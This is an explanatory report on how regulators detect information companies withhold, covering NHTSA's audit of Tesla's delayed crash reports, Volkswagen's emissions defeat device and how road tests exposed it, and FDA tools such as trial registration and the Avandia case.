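
In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit query, its standard process for checking compliance, into Tesla's reporting. Tesla had filed numerous reports "several months or more" after the crashes (Claims Journal, 2025), although the rules generally required them within one or five days of receiving notice of a crash. According to NHTSA's opening notice (2025), Tesla attributed the delays to a fault in its data collection, which it said it had since fixed. Tesla had submitted some of the reports in a single batch and others on a rolling basis.

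NHTSA's follow-up letter of 10 October, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), is a good model for questioning a company about evidence it should have supplied. It lists 123 suspect reports by number. For each one, Tesla must give the date when it first had notice of the crash, explain the delay and describe what it has done to prevent further delays.

In the letter, NHTSA also asked about crashes whose source Tesla had given as "Internal Data Process Review". The agency wanted to know what every relevant employee did to discover those crashes and when the first employee heard about each one. It also asked Tesla to explain seven other source labels, including "Employee Verbal Notification" and "NTSB", the initials of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates major crashes.

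These details matter because the reporting deadline starts when the company receives notice of a crash. Suppose an employee mentioned a crash to a colleague in March, a telemetry fault lasted until June, and Tesla filed the report in July. The fault would explain why the automated system missed the crash, but not why Tesla took four months to report it after an employee knew.

NHTSA then demanded a spreadsheet of every outage since 12 August 2021 that might have affected reporting, including each outage's start, end, cause and remedy, and the reports it delayed. Investigators can check this against the explanations for individual reports. If Tesla blames an outage for a crash it missed in May, the spreadsheet should list an outage in May, and reports of other crashes from the same days should also have been late. Inventing 123 explanations that fit a dated list of outages is much harder than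 writing one paragraph about a technical fault.

Those questions concern reports that Tesla eventually filed. NHTSA could see they were late because each one includes the month of the crash and the date of submission. Crashes that Tesla never reported have no report number, so NHTSA needed another source to find them.

In its letter, NHTSA cites a September 2025 article in The Independent about a crash that killed four people, which Tesla blamed on a drunk driver, and asks why Tesla had not reported it. Tesla may have a good answer. For example, the order did not apply if nobody had used Autopilot or FSD in the 30 seconds before the crash. But Tesla has to give a specific answer about this crash, and the question took NHTSA almost no effort to ask.

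In the letter, NHTSA also asks what Tesla does when a customer or a lawsuit alleges something that its telemetry does not support. A company that reports only what its own data confirm would not be following the order's definition of notice, and would omit the crashes in which telemetry failed. Tesla must also confirm that it has finished reviewing its backlog of old data and name any source that may still be incomplete. If it withholds documents as legally privileged, it must list each one's date, subject, author and recipients so that NHTSA knows what was withheld.

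NHTSA had asked a tougher question two weeks earlier, in the first version of the letter, dated 25 September. It said it had received information about crashes that customers had reported to Tesla and that Tesla might not have passed on. It ordered Tesla to list every reportable crash since August 2021 that the company knew of from customer claims and had not reported. The October letter omits that request without explanation. In the closest replacement, NHTSA asks Tesla to describe how it handles complaints and lawsuits, which Tesla could do accurately without mentioning any crashes it had not reported.

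Tesla's reply was due on 21 November 2025. A year later, neither the reply nor a closing notice appears to be public, so outsiders can't check Tesla's explanation. Electrek still described the inquiry as open in October 2026.

A data fault could plausibly explain the delay. Many of the 123 report numbers are consecutive, as they would be if the company were working through a backlog, and a company that wanted to hide crashes permanently would be unlikely to file them later. But a data fault doesn't fit some of the source labels well. A broken data feed shouldn't delay a report about a crash that an employee mentioned in conversation, unless that conversation also took place months after the crash.

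### Matching redacted filings to named crashes

The public sees much less of these reports than NHTSA does. The order lets companies claim confidentiality for three fields: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of what happened. Tesla redacts the narrative in 99.9% of its reports, according to Electrek, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none. Tesla argues that publication would cause it financial harm, but publishing bad news can do that as easily as publishing trade secrets.

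Electrek recovers some of the missing context by matching crash reports to local news. The public version of a report still shows the city, month, vehicle, road type and time of the crash in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), and often a speed. Electrek converts the time to local time, searches the local press for a fatal crash involving the same vehicle in the same city, and checks that no other crash that month fits. It then asks the police for their records, including any that show whether they received Tesla's raw data or only Tesla's interpretation of it.

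One match was the death of motorcyclist Leonidas Davis in Moraine, Ohio. Tesla had reported a fatal crash there between a 2024 Model X and a motorcycle at 00:09 UTC, or 8:09 pm local time in summer. Police had put the crash at about 8:15 pm. Electrek found no other fatal motorcycle crash in Moraine that month. News reports had called the car "a sedan" and never identified it as a Tesla.

By mid-October 2026, Electrek had matched nine fatal crashes, none of which the press had linked to driver assistance. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three more matches in November.

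Two of Electrek's nine cases show why it is useful to identify the crashes behind the filings. In Lake Mary, Florida, a truck hit a Model 3 that had stopped in a traffic lane of an interstate highway, and state troopers could not explain why it had stopped. Weeks later, the same thing happened to another Model 3 on a highway in Mesa, Arizona. Both drivers died. Tesla reported in its filings that both cars were at 0 mph with driver assistance engaged. Two crashes do not prove a defect, but neither police force could have noticed the similarity from its own files.

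Some of Electrek's inferences go beyond its data. It suspects that FSD was running in one crash because the car was turning left at a junction, but Tesla has redacted the field that would confirm this. A system also counts as "engaged" if it was on at any point in the 30-second window, so the label doesn't establish that the system was driving at the moment of impact or that it caused the crash.

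More importantly, Tesla had reported all nine crashes to NHTSA. Finding them exposed gaps in what the press, the public and perhaps the police knew, but not in what Tesla had told its regulator. To find crashes that a company failed to report, an investigator has to work in the opposite direction, starting with a crash in the news and looking for it in the company's filings.

In one case, Electrek noticed that a fatal crash was missing from the federal data, and it appeared in the next release. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) covers the crash, which killed Phillip Eastman in Vineland, New Jersey. NHTSA publishes the data monthly, so Tesla may have filed its report on time but too late for the previous release. Only NHTSA and Tesla can compare the exact filing date with the date Tesla was first notified of the crash.

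The redactions weaken oversight in one respect, even though NHTSA can read the full reports. NHTSA says the law forbids it to release confidential material to third parties, including state governments. The DMV learned of Cruise's omission because another agency could talk about what it had seen, which is harder when a company claims the evidence is confidential. Markey and Blumenthal noted that NHTSA appears to have the power to reject such claims and asked why it accepts Tesla's.

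A redacted narrative does not always conceal something damning. Tesla also redacted its reports on crashes involving its automated driving system, and later published all 17 narratives. Electrek, which had criticized the redactions, concluded that the system was not at fault in most of the crashes, although a few were concerning. This differs from Grossman's market for apples, where a seller with mostly good news would never hide it.

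### Estimating how many crashes are missing

Matching the company's reports with police records can also give an estimate of how many crashes are in neither. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They catch, tag and release some fish, then make a second catch and see what share of it carries tags. For crashes, the company's reports are the first catch and police records are the second.

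Suppose that a company has reported 900 crashes, that police hold records of 100 reportable crashes, and that 80 crashes appear on both lists. The company has reported 80 of the 100 crashes that police know about, or 80%. If it reports the same share of all crashes, then

total crashes = 900 × 100 ÷ 80 = 1,125

and 225 crashes are missing from its reports. Police records identify 20 of these, and the other 205 are on neither list. With only 100 police records, luck matters quite a lot. A standard 95% interval puts the total between about 1,020 and 1,225, so the number missing could be anything from 120 to 325.

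The estimate is inaccurate if the same kinds of crashes are more likely to appear on both lists. Police are more likely to attend a serious crash, and a company is more likely to hear about one. In the table, the totals are the same as before, but 1,500 crashes actually took place.

| | Actual crashes | Company reports | Police records | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 600 | 540 | 80 | 72 |
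| Minor | 900 | 360 | 20 | 8 |
| Total | 1,500 | 900 | 100 | 80 |

The company has failed to report 600 crashes, but an investigator who saw only the bottom row would again estimate 1,125 crashes and 225 missing reports. That estimate is too low because the police list contains mostly serious crashes, and the company reports 90% of those but only 40% of minor ones.

Here, estimating each group separately gives the correct totals of 600 serious crashes (540 × 80 ÷ 72) and 900 minor ones (360 × 20 ÷ 8). But this works only if investigators know which characteristic makes a crash likely to appear on both lists. The estimate of 900 is also unreliable because it is based on only eight matches.

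The Standing General Order makes the lists overlap. When a police report leads to a news story, the story gives the company notice, and the company files a report. Police recording a crash therefore makes it more likely to reach NHTSA, so the estimate comes out too low.

Other errors push the estimate up. If telemetry fails in severe crashes, the company may miss the crashes that police attend. Investigators may also fail to recognise that two records describe the same crash. If they overlooked 8 of the 80 matches, the estimate would rise from 1,125 to 1,250. NHTSA is less likely than Electrek to make this mistake, because it receives each car's full identification number and the public does not.

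The biggest practical difficulty is deciding which crashes in police records a company had to report. A police report may not mention driver assistance, because the officer has no way to know whether it was on. If investigators counted every Tesla crash in the police files, they would accuse Tesla of omitting crashes it had no duty to report. NHTSA would have to find out whether the system was engaged in each crash missing from the company's reports, and the company usually holds that information.

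### Recovering evidence from the car

Sometimes the car also holds information missing from a crash report. In April 2019, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing nearby, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone.

In the resulting lawsuit, Benavides v. Tesla, the plaintiffs asked for the data the car had recorded around the time of the crash. Tesla said it could not find the data. An expert working for the plaintiffs then copied the memory of the car's Autopilot computer and recovered the data from it. The memory also showed that the car had sent the data to Tesla's servers within minutes of the crash.

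Tesla's lawyers told the jury that the company had been clumsy but had not deliberately hidden anything. They said Tesla hadn't thought it had the data and later found that it did. This is possible, since large companies lose track of files and Tesla argued that the data helped its case. But the plaintiffs needed a forensic expert to establish something that Tesla could have learned from its own servers.

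The record of the upload was as valuable as the data. Even if the file has disappeared, a log showing that the car transmitted it removes the doubt about whether the company ever had it. In Dye's model, that doubt protects firms that stay silent. Regulators could routinely ask for such logs, which would reveal far less about a company's technology than the data would.

Recovering the evidence from this one crash was slow and expensive, and it depended on the computer surviving both the crash and the years afterwards. No agency could do this for thousands of reports a year, but an agency could do it for a few crashes in which the company's account conflicts with the police file.

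In August 2025 the jury found Tesla one-third responsible for the crash and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, though Tesla could still appeal. The jury was deciding who was to blame for the crash, so its verdict doesn't settle whether Tesla withheld the data on purpose.

### School-bus cameras and Waymo's software fix

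Some dangerous driving never appears in crash reports because nothing gets hit. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. A driverless car that passes the bus and narrowly misses a child has broken the law but not crashed, so the Standing General Order does not require a report. In May 2026 NHTSA declined to add near misses to the order because of the extra burden.

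The school district in Austin, Texas, had cameras on its buses to catch drivers who pass illegally. In November 2025, the district reported that the cameras had recorded 19 violations by Waymo's driverless cars since the start of the school year. Five happened after Waymo told the district that it had updated its software to fix the problem.

The footage was a good test of the repair because Waymo had no control over it. The district had installed the cameras for another purpose, and they recorded every passing car in the same way, so nobody had designed the test to favor the new software or embarrass the company. The test also cost little, since the cameras were already in place and someone only had to pick out the Waymo cars.

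The five later violations show that the update did not eliminate the problem. It is unclear whether the update helped, because the periods before and after it differed in length and the count excludes the times Waymo's cars stopped correctly. Five violations would be a failure rate of 0.5% if the cars met 1,000 stopped buses after the update, but 10% if they met 50. Waymo could calculate the true rate from its own data, and a regulator could ask for it.

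The violations also do not prove that Waymo concealed anything. The company may have tested the update, seen it work and believed it had fixed the fault. Software that handles every bus in a simulation can still fail on a street where a parked van hides the stop arm. Waymo issued a recall over the problem in December 2025, and in November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry covering 2,895 of its vehicles.

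## How did road tests uncover Volkswagen's emissions cheating?

US regulators relied on laboratory tests that followed a published procedure to measure diesel cars' emissions. From 2009 to 2015, Volkswagen and its subsidiaries sold about 585,000 diesels in the United States with software that recognised the test and lowered emissions during it. In 2013, researchers from West Virginia University discovered that two Volkswagens polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. Regulators did not get the company to explain the difference until September 2015.

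### How software can recognise a test

A carmaker needs a certificate from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to sell a model in the United States, and a separate approval from the California Air Resources Board (CARB) to sell it in California. Its application must include emissions results from a standard laboratory test. Technicians put the car on rollers, called a chassis dynamometer, and drive it through a fixed schedule of speeds while instruments analyse the exhaust. According to *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014), the city schedule covers 11 miles, includes 23 stops and never goes above 56 mph. The laboratory must be between 68 and 86°F.

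A fixed test schedule makes results comparable between cars, but it also produces a combination of sensor readings that almost never occurs on a real road. Volkswagen's software checked the steering wheel's position, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to Transport & Environment's *VW caught cheating emissions tests by US regulators after ICCT tip-off*. A steering wheel that stays still is an obvious sign of a test, because a car on rollers can cover 11 miles without a turn. Arvind Thiruvengadam, one of the West Virginia researchers, told Autoblog that a sensor for an open hood or disabled traction control could also reveal a test.

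Whenever the readings did not match a test, the software weakened the emission controls, and the cars released nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, at up to 35 times the US standard. That figure comes from the statement of facts that Volkswagen and the Department of Justice agreed on in 2017. The statement is also the best public account of what happened inside the company. It was negotiated and identifies managers only by letter, but Volkswagen accepted it as true.

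Volkswagen's managers had realised by 2006 that they could not build a diesel that would meet the coming limits and still attract enough American buyers. Running the emissions controls properly in the larger of the company's two engines used more AdBlue, a urea solution that cleans the exhaust, so the car would have needed a bigger tank, leaving a smaller trunk. In the smaller engine, running them properly strained the exhaust system. When parts began failing on customers' cars in 2012, engineers suspected that the software was mistaking ordinary driving for a test.

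Volkswagen made its software better at recognising emissions tests, partly by having it check whether the steering wheel was being turned. A senior manager approved the change in about April 2013, while a West Virginia University team was road-testing two of the company's cars in California.

### The device missing from the application

To cheat on the test, Volkswagen also had to leave an auxiliary emission control device out of its application. US law defines such a device as any part of the design that senses conditions such as temperature or speed and uses them to adjust the emission controls. Carmakers must describe and justify each one in their application.

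Many of these devices are legitimate. John German of the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, told LSA Magazine (2016) that a car climbing a mountain may have to switch off its controls for a while to avoid burning out the catalyst. A device becomes an illegal "defeat device" if it weakens the controls in normal driving and no exception applies. The law makes exceptions for conditions that the official test substantially includes, for protecting the vehicle from damage and for starting the engine.

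Volkswagen's employees described their diesel technology to both agencies in detail but left out the one function that would have kept the cars from being certified. The company also certified that the cars met the standards when its managers knew they didn't, so this was fraud as well as selective disclosure. But an official who repeated the tests in the application would have found nothing wrong with the results.

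The carmaker itself wrote the list of devices, so someone could discover a missing entry only by observing the car do something that no declared device could explain.

### A road test for $69,387

The ICCT hoped to show European lawmakers that low diesel emissions were achievable, and was not looking for cheating. European diesels had been polluting more on the road than in the laboratory, and the group expected the versions sold under stricter US limits to be cleaner. West Virginia University proposed a budget of about $193,662 with several options and received about $69,387, according to Thiruvengadam's *WVU Emissions Research and the VW Saga*.

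The team tested a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5, identified in its report as Vehicles A, B and C. It rented the Jetta and the X5 and got the Passat from a private owner, so no manufacturer could prepare a car for the tests. None of the cars had fault codes.

Portable equipment measured the exhaust as the cars drove. The equipment, gas bottles, driver and passenger together added more than 300 kg to each car. To check the equipment's accuracy, the researchers ran it alongside the instruments in CARB's El Monte laboratory, and the nitrogen oxide readings agreed to within about 10% in each phase of the city test.

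The tests used five local routes: a Los Angeles highway, the downtowns of Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, and a climb into the hills towards Mount Baldy. Not every car drove every route. The Passat also went from Los Angeles to Seattle and back, nearly 4,000 km.

| Car | Nitrogen oxides in CARB's laboratory, as a multiple of the legal limit | On the local road routes |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 0.5 | 15 to 35 |
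| Volkswagen Passat | 0.4 | 5 to 20 |
| BMW X5 | Not tested | 1 or less, but about 10 in the hills |

The Jetta therefore polluted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as in the laboratory. If anything, the true gap was larger, because the laboratory test includes a cold start, when emissions are usually high, whereas the team warmed up the engines before every road test.

One high road reading, like the BMW's in the hills, does not establish cheating. The limit applied to the laboratory test, no US rule required road tests of passenger cars, and a steep climb can raise emissions for legitimate reasons. The Volkswagens stood out because they passed in the laboratory but exceeded the limit on every local route, including city streets. But the Passat stayed below the limit on flat stretches of highway under cruise control, so its emissions equipment could work outside a laboratory.

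At first, German suspected a broken car, while the contractors suspected their instruments and kept recalibrating them. Thiruvengadam told Autoblog that the team also wondered whether the EPA had approved an auxiliary device, but no approved device would explain such a large gap. Thompson and colleagues proposed four engineering reasons why the Passat might do worse than the BMW, which used similar technology. The Passat might have a different control strategy, a different type of catalyst, a catalyst that was too small, or a urea system that injected less fluid so that owners could refill it less often.

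The guess about urea was a good one, since Thiruvengadam later listed hiding its use among the reasons for the defeat device. But tailpipe measurements could not distinguish bad design from deliberate cheating. The university had found a discrepancy that still needed explaining, and Thiruvengadam has stressed that it "did not find any defeat devices".

### A year of excuses

The team presented its findings in March 2014 at a conference in San Diego and published them that May. CARB had good reason to take them seriously because two of the cars had passed tests in its own laboratory. *VW's Nemesis and his Zero-Emission Dream* (Jahn, 2016) reports that CARB's deputy head, Alberto Ayala, initially believed Volkswagen had a technical problem and worked with the company's engineers for months to solve it.

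Volkswagen engineers formed a task force to handle the regulators' questions. In April 2014, members briefed a manager on the fines the company could face if regulators discovered the device. Oliver Schmidt, the company's chief environmental compliance officer in the US, wrote to a colleague that "it should first be decided whether we are honest". Managers decided to conceal the device while appearing to cooperate.

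At a meeting on 1 October 2014, Volkswagen's staff blamed driving patterns and technical faults. They also told CARB that the road tests' calibration was off, according to Insurance Journal's *How Regulators Caught Volkswagen's Diesel Deception* (2015). CARB's spokesman, Stanley Young, said in Kim and Kerley's *How Volkswagen Fooled Regulators Around the World* (2015) that the company had a new theory at meeting after meeting. CARB's engineers tried to fix the problem themselves in the laboratory and got the same result each time.

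In December, Volkswagen presented its own tests, attributed the emissions to "various technical issues and unexpected in-use conditions", and agreed to recall the cars for a software update. Ewing reports in *Inside VW's campaign of trickery* that regulators accepted the company's assurances and let the 2015 diesels go on sale. That looks like their worst mistake, because they gave up their strongest leverage for a repair that nobody outside the company had tested.

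Volkswagen eventually updated about 280,000 cars. They polluted less afterwards but still exceeded the limit. The update also installed the steering-wheel check, which made the defeat device better at recognising tests. German found this baffling, because the company could have used the same update to remove the device without anyone knowing.

When CARB tested the repair, its engineers kept the car running past the end of the official schedule. Ewing reports that nitrogen oxides rose after about 23 minutes, one minute after the standard cycle would have finished. The cars' diagnostic data also showed that they ran more cleanly cold than warm. Every other car did the opposite, because emission controls work better once they have heated up. Traffic, hills or a badly calibrated instrument would not easily explain this difference.

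Each variation in the testing ruled out an innocent explanation. A poor driver or a steep road could explain high emissions outside the laboratory, but not a jump in emissions in the laboratory just after the test ended. CARB shared its results with Volkswagen on 8 July 2015, but the company still didn't change its account.

### What forced the admission

The regulators then threatened not to certify Volkswagen's 2016 diesels, which the company could not sell in the United States without certificates. Until then, Volkswagen had been able to stall and keep selling cars while its engineers debated the data. The threat led managers to request a briefing, which took place on 27 July.

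On 5 August, two Volkswagen employees met a CARB official in Michigan and again said nothing about the defeat device. On 18 August, managers approved a script for continuing the concealment at a meeting with CARB the next day, because they hoped to get the 2016 models approved.

At the meeting in El Monte on 19 August, one employee disobeyed instructions and told CARB that some of the cars treated their emissions differently on the rollers than on the road, according to the Department of Justice. Two days later, a Volkswagen representative told a senior EPA official about the deception, minutes before the official was due to speak at a conference.

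Volkswagen formally admitted on 3 September that all three generations of its smaller engine had a second calibration intended to run only during certification tests, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. Even then, the manager who made the admission gave the false impression that he hadn't known about the calibration before. EPA made the case public on 18 September.

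The threat to withhold certificates was decisive, but the admission came from an employee who departed from the company's script. If everyone had followed it, Volkswagen might have held out longer, though probably not indefinitely, because CARB's measurements had already contradicted the company's explanations and the 2016 models would have remained unsold.

A similar refusal had failed that spring. In January 2015, CARB told Volkswagen that it would not approve the 2016 models with the larger, 3.0-litre engine until Audi, the subsidiary that had developed the engine, confirmed that the models did not have the same problem. Audi's staff said in a presentation on 24 March that they didn't, and CARB approved them the next day. The engine turned out to have a defeat device too.

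The difference was that CARB had its own data on the smaller engine but had to rely on Audi's statements about the larger one. Withholding approval gives a firm a strong reason to explain a discrepancy, but a false explanation can satisfy the regulator if the regulator has no way to test it.

As an admission neared, Volkswagen's American lawyers were preparing an order to preserve documents, and some employees in Germany who expected to receive it destroyed records on US emissions first. That may have protected individuals, but the defeat device was still in hundreds of thousands of customers' cars. The company pleaded guilty in 2017 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties, according to the Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

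### Why routine checks missed it

EPA had two ways to check cars after they went on sale, and neither revealed a problem in six years. Yacobucci (2015) explains in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* that carmakers ran the main programme themselves, retesting cars that customers had been driving. EPA also tested vehicles at its own laboratory in Michigan, but only a few dozen a year, some chosen at random and others based on the carmakers' data or consumer complaints.

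A single test on an unfamiliar schedule would have been more useful to EPA than all its routine tests. The routine tests used the same rollers and published schedules as the certification test, so the defeat device would have detected them however many cars EPA tested and whether or not the carmaker was present.

EPA had been catching manufacturers with defeat devices since the 1970s, including Volkswagen in 1973, and had accused seven makers of truck engines of using them in 1998. Heavy trucks already had to meet emission limits on the road, but passenger cars did not, so a carmaker that knew every condition of the laboratory test could design its cars to meet the limits only under those conditions.

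### Europe had the measurements first

European officials had evidence of high road emissions before anyone in the United States did. By 2011, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had found that diesels exceeded nitrogen oxide limits by an average of four to seven times on certain routes. These findings prompted the ICCT to commission the American study. ICCT (2014) then combined the American results with European ones in an analysis of 15 diesels over 97 trips.

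Enforcement did not follow. The Commission set up a group to design better tests, which could help with future cars but did nothing about those already on sale. Transport & Environment, a campaign group, says European authorities received the same information about Volkswagen as their American counterparts but did not investigate.

Part of the reason was that carmakers chose which national authority would approve a model and paid for the service, and every other EU country had to accept the result. German told LSA Magazine that manufacturers looked for the country that would enforce the rules least. EU emission limits also applied only when a car was produced, according to Yacobucci, so Europe had no equivalent of the American programme for testing cars in use.

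The rules were vague as well. After the scandal, the British, French and German governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. About 90% exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, on average by more than six times. The makers did not deny that their cars had devices that weakened the emissions controls, but they claimed legal exemptions, for example for certain air temperatures. EU law had not defined terms such as "normal use" clearly enough to settle the argument. German considers most of these claims bogus on engineering grounds.

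American regulators made more progress than European ones with fewer measurements because they could demand an explanation from Volkswagen, test it in their own laboratory and refuse the next certificate. Nobody in Europe was both willing and able to do all of that.

### Tests that carmakers can't prepare for

On 25 September 2015, days after exposing Volkswagen, CARB and EPA told carmakers that they would start screening for defeat devices. In its letter, quoted in the forum thread *Volkswagen Group Massive Emissions Fraud Scheme*, CARB mentioned special driving cycles and checks of the cars' diagnostic systems, but did not describe the cycles. The agencies also continued the standard tests, so they could still compare models.

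The new method produced a result in less than six weeks. In *Defeat Device Screening Volkswagen Group of America, Inc* (2015), a letter of 2 November, CARB told the company that an Audi A6 and a Volkswagen Touareg, both with the 3.0-litre engine, behaved like the cars in which it had already admitted cheating. EPA had found the same behaviour in another Touareg, and Canada's environment ministry had found it in a Porsche Cayenne. CARB's Touareg failed even the ordinary certification test for nitrogen oxides.

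EPA's announcement, reprinted in ScienceBlog's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Additional Clean Air Act Violations* (2015), describes software that switched out of its low-emission mode one second after the initial phases of the test ended. Volkswagen denied the same day that the engine contained any forbidden software. Seventeen days later, Audi's representatives admitted to three undeclared devices and, under EPA questioning, conceded that one was a defeat device. According to EPA's *All 3.0-Liter Diesel Engine Vehicles Affected* (2015), the problem affected every model year since 2009.

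The agencies moved quickly partly because they now knew what to look for and Volkswagen had lost its credibility. Screening still required "substantial resources", as CARB complained in its letter, and CARB offered to take any information that reduced the work into account when deciding on enforcement.

Researchers can also read the software instead of driving the car. Contag and colleagues (2017) spent a year doing this, according to UC San Diego's *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests* (2017). They got copies of the code from Volkswagen's maintenance website and car enthusiasts' forums. Of about 900 versions, some 400 contained instructions for getting around emissions tests. The code could store up to ten profiles of possible tests, and the engineers had labelled it an "acoustic condition", as if it controlled engine noise.

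The label matches a 2006 email in the Department of Justice statement, in which a Volkswagen engineer warned that the "acoustic function" borrowed from Audi was pure cheating. An inspector who read only the labels would have missed it. Software analysis can cover hundreds of versions without requiring a car, and unlike tailpipe measurements, it reveals how a device works. But Contag and colleagues already knew that the device existed. Searching unfamiliar code for an undiscovered trick is much harder, and someone still has to measure how much pollution results.

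The researchers also found a cruder trick in the Fiat 500X, made by Fiat Chrysler. Its emission controls worked fully for only 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started, about as long as many tests last. A regulator could detect this by running the test for half an hour.

In the United States, the agencies' new screening covered every light diesel vehicle from the 2015 and 2016 model years, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. It led EPA to accuse Fiat Chrysler of violations in Jeep Grand Cherokees and Ram pickups, about 100,000 of them according to Capitol Weekly's *California story*. *On-Road and Chassis Dynamometer Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Passenger Cars*, by Besch, Chalagalla and Carder, describes how West Virginia University repeated its original method on five of these vehicles, testing them both on rollers and on the road.

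Regulators also uncovered a later case by asking questions at the approval stage. The engine maker Cummins announced an internal review in 2019 after EPA and CARB raised concerns about certifying its engines for new Ram pickups. It later settled claims over defeat devices in hundreds of thousands of trucks.

Hino, a truck maker owned by Toyota, went further than any of them. When it agreed to plead guilty in 2025, it admitted that its engineers had altered some test results and invented others without running a test. Unusual driving schedules can't expose invented results, so an agency has to test the engine itself or ask for the raw data behind the results.

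## How do drug regulators find trial data that companies leave out?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, routinely asks drug companies for the kind of raw data that could have exposed Hino's invented engine tests. It also uses three other tools to find what companies leave out.

| Tool | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Registering trials before they start | Trials that ended without published results | Errors and omissions within a trial |
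| Reanalysing patient-level data | Side effects that the company miscounted or left out of its summary | Anything the clinics never wrote down |
| Inspecting trial sites and original records | Altered, missing or invented records | Problems at sites that inspectors don't visit |
| Safety reporting after approval | Harms too rare or slow to appear in trials | Harms that doctors don't connect with the drug |

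Each tool makes the others more useful. A reviewer can use a list of trials to see which data to ask for, and an inspector can then compare that data with a hospital's files.

### A complete list of trials

A company or researcher registers a trial by entering it in a public database, usually the US government's ClinicalTrials.gov, at about the time the first patient enrols. The entry states the trial's main outcome, the measurement used to judge whether the drug worked. Nobody knows the result yet, so a company can't register only its successes. The same would be true of an AI lab that registered its model evaluations in advance.

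The FDA had a private list of trials long before the public one existed. Companies must register with the agency every trial they intend to use to win approval, according to *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, a study of antidepressant research. The FDA's files therefore include the trials that failed.

In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues used those files to compare the FDA's verdicts on 74 antidepressant trials, which had over 12,000 patients, with the articles published in medical journals. Their counts appear in *Reporting bias in medical research*, a review that found similar problems in 40 areas of medicine.

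| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published | Published as positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 37 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 14 | 11 |
| Total | 74 | 51 | 48 |

The FDA considered 51% of the trials positive, but 94% of the published ones appeared positive. The drugs also looked about a third more effective in the journals than in the FDA's files.

Missing trials explain only half of the gap. If all 51 published articles had been accurate, 37 of them, or 73%, would have been positive. Another 11 articles described unsuccessful trials favourably, which raised the share to 94%.

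A complete list of trials reveals the 23 unpublished ones, but not the 11 misleading articles, because those trials were published. To catch them, a researcher needs to know what each trial was originally designed to measure. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases* found that some articles had left out unfavourable outcomes or swapped the main outcome for a secondary one. Such selective reporting can make a useless drug look effective, because some outcomes may look good by chance. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of looking good on any one measure, and a trial has ten independent measures, the chance that at least one looks good is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

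Companies can also publish a failed trial without revealing that it failed. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* followed up the same 74 trials and found 23 that had appeared only in articles combining several trials. Only 12% of those articles examined whether the drug beat a placebo. One trial of the antidepressant duloxetine contributed to 44 publications, so anyone checking only whether trials had been published would have counted it as published.

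The FDA had reviewed all 74 trials, so it was not deceived. Doctors had incomplete evidence, though, and outsiders sometimes had to use freedom of information law to get the rest of it.

Reporting seems to have improved since. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases* added 31 trials of newer antidepressants to Turner's 74. Subtracting his counts from the new totals suggests that journals published 11 of the 16 newer negative trials, compared with 14 of the 36 older ones. These numbers are small, and other things changed over the same period, so registration may not explain all of the improvement.

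### Avandia and the uncounted heart problems

Reviewers can use patient-level data, the record of each participant, to find problems that a company's summary leaves out. Suppose a summary reports that 1% of patients had heart attacks in both the drug and placebo groups. In the individual records, a reviewer might find six patients on the drug who went to hospital with chest pain, dropped out the next day and were left out of the count.

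Finding what was missing from the evidence on the diabetes pill Avandia (rosiglitazone) took both a list of trials and individual patient records. The FDA approved the drug in 1999 for the British company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK). *Rosiglitazone: a case of regulatory hubris* describes an early warning from the small trials before approval, in which patients on the drug had heart problems linked to poor blood flow at 1.8 times the usual rate. The margin of error ran from 0.9 to 3.6 times, so this could have been chance. European regulators insisted on a further trial after approval, called RECORD, to find out.

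In 2004 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GSK for concealing unfavourable trials of its antidepressant Paxil in children. GSK settled and agreed to post its trial results online, including those for its diabetes drug Avandia.

Nissen and Wolski (2007), in *Effect of rosiglitazone on the risk of myocardial infarction and death*, searched GSK's new registry, the FDA's website and the medical literature. They pooled 42 trials because most had too few heart attacks to be informative on their own. Patients on rosiglitazone, sold as Avandia, had a 43% higher risk of heart attack (95% confidence interval 3% to 98%). The result was barely statistically significant, but Avandia had sales of about $3.4 billion a year, so even a modest increase in risk could have affected many people.

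Nissen had also asked GSK for patient-level data. GSK would provide it only if one of its own statisticians did the analysis, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Staff Report on GlaxoSmithKline and the Diabetes Drug Avandia* (2010). Nissen refused, so he and Wolski worked from summaries and could not check whether the trials had counted heart attacks correctly.

GSK obtained a leaked copy of Nissen's paper from one of the journal's reviewers weeks before publication. GSK's statistician concluded that there was "no statistical reason for disregarding the findings". On 8 May 2007 GSK's head of research emailed colleagues that the FDA, Nissen and GSK had all estimated a comparable increase in the risk of heart problems, from 30% to 43%. He also mentioned a study GSK had commissioned that found no significant problem. GSK then publicly attacked the paper.

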